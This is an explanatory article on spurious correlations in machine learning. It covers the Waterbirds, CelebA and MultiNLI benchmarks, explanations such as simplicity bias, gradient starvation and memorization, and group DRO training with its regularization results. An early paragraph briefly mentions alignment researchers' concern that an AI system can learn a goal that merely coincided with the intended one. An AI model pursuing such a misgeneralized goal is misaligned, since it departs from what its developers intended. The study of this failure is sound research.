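# Spurious-correlation benchmarks, group-robust training, and their use in AI alignment research

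## What is a spurious correlation, and how do Waterbirds and CelebA test for one?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the correct label and a feature of the input that does not determine that label. For example, most photographs of seabirds have water in them. A model that learns from such photographs to tell seabirds from woodland birds can get most of them right by checking for water, but it will then misclassify a gull standing among trees. The bird is the core feature, which the label should depend on, and the water is a spurious feature, or proxy.

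The problem is old and has had many names, including dataset bias and shortcut learning. Around 2019, researchers began measuring it on shared benchmarks and proposing training methods to improve scores on them. The main benchmarks were Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs, and a hair-colour task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are interested in this work because a system can also learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

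Statisticians use the word "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious, but each can still be used to predict the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on the causal definition. Authors called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a person would use, or caused social harm. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore partly a judgement about what the model is for. That judgement is easy for Waterbirds because its designers built the correlation into the dataset.

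### Training by average loss

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. For each training example a loss function measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label: a model that gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a pelican incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters that make the average of these losses as small as possible over the n training examples:

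$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is the input, y the label and ℓ the loss. The formula has no term for why the model makes a prediction. If the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 whether it relied on the pelican's bill or the sea behind it.

Three papers from 2018 found models exploiting spurious correlations in data that nobody had deliberately designed to contain them. One studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and when asked for a contradiction they often used a word like "nobody" or "never". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text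 classifier on the second sentence alone. It still chose the right label 67% of the time on one large dataset, SNLI, and about 53% of the time on another, MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A camera trap does not move, so its background hardly changes. They trained the network on pictures that some of the cameras took on even-numbered days, and tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from new cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The background was probably not the only cause, because when they cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error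 rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The paper also has an illustration that became better known than the experiment, in which a commercial tagging service identified a cow in an Alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. Later authors often retell this as a classifier confusing cows with camels, though Beery and colleagues trained no such classifier.

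The medical case is the most thoroughly documented. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health, so an X-ray's source was a strong predictor of its label. Networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Zech and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on new images from those systems, but only 0.815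 on images from the third, in Indiana.

The move to Indiana is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. To test whether the model was using the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 positive cases, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the controlled comparison is good evidence about its cause.

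### Building Waterbirds

In all three cases, the researchers had to infer the proxy after the fact and could not easily vary it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset in which they knew the proxy and controlled its strength. They needed it to test group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss.

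Waterbirds is built from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, each with a species label and a pixel-level mask of the bird. It labels seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. The labelling was slightly careless. The original script searched for the letters "tern", so it also labelled the Western Meadowlark a waterbird, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out. Each bird was then cut out along its mask and pasted onto a new background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds were ocean and natural lake, and the land backgrounds were bamboo forest and broadleaf forest.

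In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, the rare cases in which the background would predict the wrong label. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

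In the test set, however, each kind of bird appears on water and on land equally often, so that the rare combinations have enough pictures for a reliable score. The groups are the same as in training but their proportions differ, which researchers call subpopulation shift. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set, which they used to choose settings, in the same way. As a result, it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They say that a practitioner would seldom have such a validation set, and that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier without it.

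### A classifier that looks only at the background

A hypothetical classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. The table compares its performance in each group with that of a real network, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained in the ordinary way in *Just Train Twice*. The group sizes come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only classifier | Ordinary training (Liu and colleagues) |
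|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 72.6% |

The imaginary classifier is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Answering "landbird" for every image would give 77%. The classifier is wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

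The average conceals this because it weights every group by its size:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} p_g \, a_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of examples in group g and $a_g$ the accuracy there. Waterbirds on land make up 56/4,795, or 1.2%, of the training data. A model could miss every single one and lose 1.2 points. Nor would the usual precaution help, which is to hold back some of the data at random and test on that. Held-back data would have the same 95-to-5 split, and the background-only classifier would score about 95% on it too.

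On the balanced test set it would get exactly half the images right, but most published averages on Waterbirds do not reflect that balance. Sagawa and colleagues computed the accuracy in each group, then averaged them using the *training* proportions as weights, to estimate performance on data like the training data. Weighted this way, the four accuracies in the last column of the table average 97.3%, the figure Liu and colleagues reported. A plain count over the test images would give the same network 86%.

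### Hair colour and negation

Waterbirds is artificial, so a method might succeed on it for reasons specific to cut-and-paste images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added two tasks from existing datasets that already contained a spurious correlation.

CelebA contains celebrity portraits, each tagged with a list of attributes. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature, and gender, as recorded in the dataset's "male" tag, is the spurious one. The training set has 162,770 images: 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women, and 1,387 of blond men.

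In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour well only for men, whereas in Waterbirds both backgrounds predict the type of bird well. Only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that assumes a man is not blond will almost always be right. But only 24% of the women are blond, so assuming that a woman is blond will usually be wrong. A classifier that made both assumptions would be right on 55% of the training images, compared with 85% if it labelled everyone "not blond". Gender therefore can't replace hair colour on this dataset, but it can bias a classifier against "blond" when the face is a man's, which causes errors on the 1,387 blond men.

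The third task is the language-inference problem that Gururangan and colleagues had examined, on the MultiNLI dataset. The labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains any of the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Since the official test labels are not public, Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it afresh, keeping half for training. That gives 206,175 training pairs in six groups:

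| Label | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |

Of the 14,671 pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions. The rest are pairs like "that's not too bad" followed by "it's better than nothing", which the dataset labels neutral. Negation is a weaker proxy than the other two and appears in only 7% of the examples, so a model that used it alone would do poorly. It is also a less clear case of a spurious correlation, because a word such as "never" does affect what a sentence means, while a lake behind a bird has no bearing on its species. The shortcut is to predict a contradiction from the negation word regardless of the first sentence.

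### What ordinary training scores

For the two image tasks Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned from a large general collection of photographs, and for MultiNLI they used BERT, a language model of the same period. They trained each in the ordinary way until it fitted its training data almost perfectly. The results, from 2019, were these:

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
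|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The CelebA figure is lower than a coin toss would give. The clearest evidence that gender is responsible comes from people with the same hair color. In later runs by Liu and colleagues, the network recognized 89.1% of blond women as blond, but only 47.2% of blond men. Improving on blond men would also have done little for the network's average accuracy. They make up less than 1% of the portraits, so going from 41% to 100% on them would raise the average by only about half a percentage point.

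The network's 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land is poor, but a network that used only the background would have got all of them wrong, so this one must have used the bird as well. Networks tested on these benchmarks generally use both the core feature and the proxy, and the proxy outweighs the core feature in some of the cases where they disagree.

Worst-group scores are also less precise than averages. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so the 41.1% score corresponds to 74 correctly classified photographs, and each additional one would raise it by more than half a point. The worst-performing group is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment with negation, but according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

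The networks tested in 2019 learned to classify the minority groups in their training data. On Waterbirds, the network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but mislabelled 40% of new images of waterbirds on land. A network this large can memorize rare examples without learning anything that applies to similar ones. The usual remedy for such overfitting is regularization, which is any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as penalizing large parameter values or stopping training early. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set, ordinary training got 86.2% of the training images right, compared with 100% after 300 passes. Stopping early did not by itself improve accuracy on the worst group, but group DRO depended heavily on regularization.

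Later results for ordinary training on Waterbirds are somewhat better, partly because the score depends on the training recipe. In 2021, Liu and colleagues got 72.6% on the worst group, choosing their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained the same type of network and got 74.9%. Their average accuracy was 93.6%, but this is a plain count over test images, so it isn't comparable with the 97.3% above. Newer networks can still have the problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 73.9% on the worst group for a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model that handles both images and text, without training it on the dataset. They told it to ignore the background, and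 it scored 70.6% on the worst group, though some of its errors may come from uncertainty about which species count as waterbirds. The highest of these figures is 94.9%, which *$A^2$* (2026) reports for a classifier on the largest DINOv2 network, which was trained on images without labels. That result is helped somewhat by the birds' tendency to be in the middle of the picture.

Scores by group show where a network fails but not why. A network that mislabels a pelican in a forest may never have developed an internal representation of the pelican's shape, or it may have one and give it too little weight. To study what a network represents, researchers use linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They freeze the network, feed it a set of inputs, and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each input.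 Then they fit a linear classifier to predict a known property from those numbers alone. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of a language model that reads computer code, where a probe after each layer might predict how many lines the code has. On Waterbirds, one could fit one probe for the kind of bird and another for the background, using the same activations. If the bird probe does well on new images from the minority groups, then a linear classifier can recover the kind of bird from the activations, but the network's own answer may not depend on that information.

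## Why do networks rely on the proxy when the intended feature is also available?

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, and the background matches the label only 95% of the time. A network could score perfectly by using the bird alone, but ordinary training does not produce such a network. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain this. Most of the proofs, and the cleanest experiments, use artificial data in which researchers could set the difficulty of each feature.

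Sometimes a proxy is worth using because it carries information that the core feature lacks. If a chest X-ray is ambiguous, the hospital it came from is real evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia, so long as the hospitals' rates stay the same. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out the best weights for a linear model in which both features are noisy. The lowest training error comes from giving the core feature a share of

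$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

where the two σ² are the variances of the noise in the proxy and in the core feature. If both are equally noisy, each gets half the weight. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has a related proof that using a proxy can lower the error on new data from the training distribution. But Ye and colleagues put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the bird and 5% for the background, which gives the bird a share of 1. Something else must explain why networks use the background.

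### Simplicity and availability

One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to find simple functions before complex ones. Researchers had mostly considered this bias beneficial, since it could explain why very large networks do not overfit badly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it also causes reliance on proxies. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature.

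Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, each enough to predict the label perfectly. One cut along the first coordinate separates the two classes, but along each of the other 49 the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. After training, they scrambled one set of coordinates at a time by swapping in values from other examples. Scrambling the simple first coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex ones made no difference. When they removed the simple coordinate and trained again, the networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

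The same pattern appeared in images with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit to classify the images, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these tests the simple feature predicted every label, so the networks could fit the data without using any other feature. Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Waterbirds, in which they added noise to the simple coordinate until it could predict only 95% of the labels and left the complex coordinates perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. They fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of those for which the simple coordinate predicted the wrong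 label.

Shah and colleagues only hypothesized that real proxies are simple in this sense. Counting pieces works for coordinates designed for the purpose, but it is hard to apply to a feature such as a bamboo forest. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work relied on partly synthetic datasets because it had no general definition of a feature, and supplies one for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias may also matter where there is no proxy, since *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can harm a group in balanced data if the group's examples are more complex for the model.

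In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "simple". A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two correlated features and made one more available by scaling it up. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias.

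With enough scaling, networks favoured a feature that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Size is one thing that makes a feature more available in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a standard network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. They then made the background in Waterbirds images less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. This is more direct evidence about Waterbirds than the band experiments provide. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large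 general collection of photographs.

### How one feature holds back another

Availability explains which feature a network learns first, but not why it does not go on to learn the other. The usual explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory.

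Training adjusts a network in proportion to the gradient of the loss. With the logarithmic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start p is about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to recognize water, and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 for a gull over the sea. For this picture, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so its contribution is a fiftieth of what it was. The picture also shows the gull's bill, but the network now learns little about the bill from it because the picture has almost no influence on the parameters.

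Pezeshki and colleagues defined starvation as occurring when strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to another. Using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as linear in its parameters, they proved that starvation occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability.

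As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues penalized large output scores instead of large weights. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly still contribute to the gradient. On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. On coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes.

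These results are only indirect evidence for starvation, because limiting a network's confidence could help for other reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings using information that a practitioner may lack. They tuned the digit experiment on the test distribution, and for CelebA they tuned four settings, two for each hair colour.

### Delay and persistence

Starvation weakens the learning signal for the core feature but doesn't remove it, because examples where the proxy doesn't match the label still contribute. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how long a network then takes to learn the core feature. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten of these numbers, and the proxy was the product of four others. Products of more numbers are harder for a network to learn, so the researchers could adjust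 the difficulty of each feature without changing the correlation between them.

Networks learned the core feature later when the proxy was easier or the correlation was stronger. A proxy only slightly easier than the core feature was enough to cause a delay. Strengthening the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, after which training time rose sharply.

Part of the delay follows from the arithmetic of starvation. Suppose the proxy agrees with the label on a fraction q of the examples, and that part of the network has learned the proxy as well as possible, so it gives probability q to whichever label the proxy indicates. Each majority example then contributes 1 − q to the gradient for the core feature, and each minority example contributes q. The average is

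$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

compared with 0.5 if there had been no proxy. The signal is therefore 4q(1 − q) times its normal strength: 36% when the proxy is right 90% of the time, 19% at 95%, and 4% at 99%.

The networks eventually learned the core feature even when the proxy was right 99% of the time, but they also kept using the proxy. Separate sets of neurons came to encode the two features, and when the correlation was strong, the proxy neurons continued to influence the output long after the core feature had emerged. Their influence faded when the correlation was weak, such as when the proxy was right 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute the proxy's persistence to the network's limited confidence in the core feature. Until the network is fully confident, a proxy that is usually right still reduces the average loss.

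On functions that a network learns in stages, it learned parts of the core feature and the proxy at the same time, rather than one after the other. This is a problem for methods that look for minority examples among a network's early mistakes.

Two papers support parts of this account with proofs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, again under the neural tangent kernel, that early in training a network learns a frequent and strong proxy faster than the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed all of a two-layer network's training without that approximation. The label depended on whether two inputs had different signs, which no linear function can compute, and a third input served as the proxy. The network's weights for both features grew at similar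 rates at first, but the proxy had a large head start. Once the proxy had made the network confident on the majority, it suppressed the core feature. Accuracy tended to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, after enough training to learn the core feature if there had been no proxy.

The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations and simplified analysis give a result similar to that of Qiu and colleagues. If the minority is large enough, the network recovers the core feature but also retains the proxy. Both teams gave their networks a constant supply of new examples, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds sees the same few exceptions in every pass and can memorize them.

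### Failure on easy tasks

In all these explanations, the core feature is harder to learn than the proxy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether ordinary training would still fail if the core feature were no harder to learn. They defined a class of easy tasks in which a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly using the core feature, while the proxy takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Linear classifiers still relied on the proxy, which Nagarajan and colleagues traced to two imbalances in the data.

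They call one a geometric skew. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier that separates the classes with the widest margin, which is also the classifier that achieves a fixed margin with the smallest weights. In image data, they observed that separating the examples by the core feature takes larger weights as the dataset grows, probably because a larger dataset contains more unusual examples. Separating a few minority examples therefore takes much smaller weights than separating the full dataset. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the proxy for the majority and a modest amount of the core feature for the minority.

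Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the minority by the core feature, divided by the size needed for all the data. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the proxy satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If r is 0.01, the proxy's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the proxy would then lower an example's score by at least 1.6, which is more than the margin of 1 that the classifier guarantees. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on the proxy's weight goes to zero and the classifier stops using the proxy.

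The other imbalance, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Early on, every example contributes about equally, so the proxy's weight grows in proportion to how often it is right minus how often it is wrong, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for a proxy that is right 95% of the time. Later steps can correct this, but only slowly, because the loss is already low and the gradients are small. The proxy's share of the output shrinks as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it would require squaring the training time.

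To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which the proxy was right exactly half the time, then copied the examples where it was right until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the proxy, even though copying images does not change the geometry of the data. Nagarajan and colleagues' proofs cover only linear classifiers, and they expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways.

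### Memorizing the exceptions

Small weights also play a part in an explanation of why larger models can do worse on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied a linear model in which every example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. In the majority a equals y, and in the minority it is the opposite. The input has three parts:

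$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The last part is a noise vector of N random numbers unrelated to the label. If N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. The model can then memorize an example, which here means correcting its score on that example by adding a multiple of the example's noise vector to its weights, while leaving its scores on the other examples almost unchanged.

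With enough noise dimensions many sets of weights fit all the training data, and training without regularization converges on the direction of the smallest set:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 of them in the minority, with σ_core = 1, σ_spu = 0 and σ_noise = 1. A correction of size c to one example then adds about c² to the squared norm of the weights.

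A model that uses only the proxy can give it a weight of 1. All 990 majority examples then score 1, as required. The 10 minority examples score −1 and need a correction of 2 each, so the total is 1² + 10 × 2² = 41.

A model that uses only the core feature has more to memorize because that feature is noisy. The feature has the wrong sign for about 16% of the examples, or about 159 of them. Each of these needs a correction of more than 1 whatever weight the model gives the feature, so the total correction is above 159. Many other examples have the right sign but too small a value, and correcting them as well brings the smallest possible total to about 460. Using the proxy instead requires less than a tenth of that.

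The corrections do not help with new examples. The random noise in a new example of a waterbird on land is unrelated to anything in the weights, so its score depends on the proxy and the model misclassifies it. If the groups were balanced, the proxy would have 500 exceptions and a penalty of about 2,000, and the core feature would have a lower penalty.

The smallest solution can also mix the two features. Sagawa and colleagues proved that under stricter conditions, with fewer than one example in 2,000 in the minority and an almost noiseless proxy, the smallest solution of any kind misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group. They also showed that a model with no noise dimensions can keep that error below a quarter if the training loss weights each group equally. Reweighting does not change the large model's result, because once the model can satisfy every constraint, its smallest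 solution is the same whatever the weights.

They found the same trend in image classifiers trained with this reweighting. On CelebA they varied the width of a small ResNet. The narrowest version had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while versions wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds they varied the number of random features computed from a frozen, pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and models that fitted the training data perfectly did no better than 42.4%.

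Cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA, reversed the trend. Larger models now did better on the worst group, and worst-group error fell to 15.1%. This is good evidence for the memorization account, since removing majority examples removes the advantage of using the proxy.

### Where the explanations conflict

Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature, while Nagarajan's and Sagawa's teams each proved that linear classifiers can rely heavily on a proxy. These results are compatible because Hermann's proof concerns a very wide network fitted to a whole distribution, which leaves out memorization of particular examples and the effects of early stopping. Nonlinearity therefore makes the problem worse but is not required for it.

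Studies disagree more sharply over whether networks learn the core feature at all. Shah and colleagues found networks that were completely insensitive to the complex features, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that networks always learned the core feature eventually. The amount of data is probably part of the reason, since a network that is continually trained on new exceptions to the proxy cannot just memorize them. Networks trained on Waterbirds fall in between, since they use both the bird and the background.

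The effect of model size is the least settled. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group when they reweighted the groups. With ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every model size. Their Waterbirds experiment kept the pretrained network fixed and changed only what they built on top of it, so they did not test fine-tuning larger pretrained networks.

Their toy model suggests that pretraining could remove the effect. If a pretrained network already represents birds cleanly, σ_core is small, few examples need memorizing, and the network favors the core feature at any size. The high worst-group accuracy of the classifier on the largest DINOv2 network fits this, but that result does not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining quality. But Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased and that pretrained ones were still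 sensitive to the background. Ye and colleagues found that further ordinary training of a pretrained network degraded its core features when those were noisier than the proxy.

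## How does group DRO work, and why did it need strong regularization?

Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks in 2019, after other researchers had used the same objective for shifts in label frequencies and data sources. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model doesn't receive that label as input, so it can classify new images without one.

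### The objective

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst case over a set of distributions it might meet later. If the set contains everything within some distance of the training data, it covers many kinds of shift, but the worst case may be one that would never occur. Sagawa and colleagues used prior knowledge of the proxy to choose a smaller set. They divided the training data into m groups and allowed any mixture of those groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on group g, and let $q_g$ be that group's share of the mixture. The objective is

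$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g} q_g = 1$$

The inner maximum looks hard to compute because there are infinitely many mixtures. But the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the mixture consists entirely of that group. The objective therefore reduces to

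$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose a network's losses on Waterbirds are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.10 for waterbirds on water, 0.90 for landbirds on water and 1.20 for waterbirds on land. Its average loss is 0.11 with the group sizes of the training set, and would be 0.56 if the groups were equally common. Group DRO tries to lower the loss on the worst possible mixture of groups, which here is 1.20 because that mixture contains only waterbirds on land.

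### The training algorithm

The simplest way to lower the largest group loss would be to find the worst group at each step and train only on that. An earlier algorithm worked roughly like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version keeps a weight for every group and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
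2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where ℓ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's weight.

The parameters move to reduce the loss while the weights move to increase it. In practice each step uses a batch of examples, so several groups' weights can change at once:

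$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta_q L_h}}$$

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 0.5. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and the second 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60, so the next gradient step counts the second group about one and a half times as much as the first. If the losses never changed, ten updates would leave the first group with less than 2% of the weight. Normally the extra weight brings the second group's loss down, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

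For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the best achievable value, with an error proportional to 1/√T. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm worked well in the experiments and added less than 5% to the running time.

### A perfect fit leaves nothing to reweight

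Sagawa and colleagues first ran group DRO with standard settings, training the networks until they fitted their data. On CelebA, this left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 41.1%.

Group DRO needed strong regularization because it controls the loss on each group's training examples, while the networks were failing on new examples. A loss can't be negative, so if the average loss over the training set is zero, the loss on every group is zero too. A network that fits every training example has therefore already minimized the largest group loss, even if it memorized the blond men individually.

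Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by keeping the networks from fitting every training example. One method was a much stronger penalty on large weights. They raised the coefficient from 0.0001, the standard for this kind of network, to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The other method was to stop training early, after one pass through the image datasets or three passes through MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training and test data.

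| Settings | Task | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
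| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

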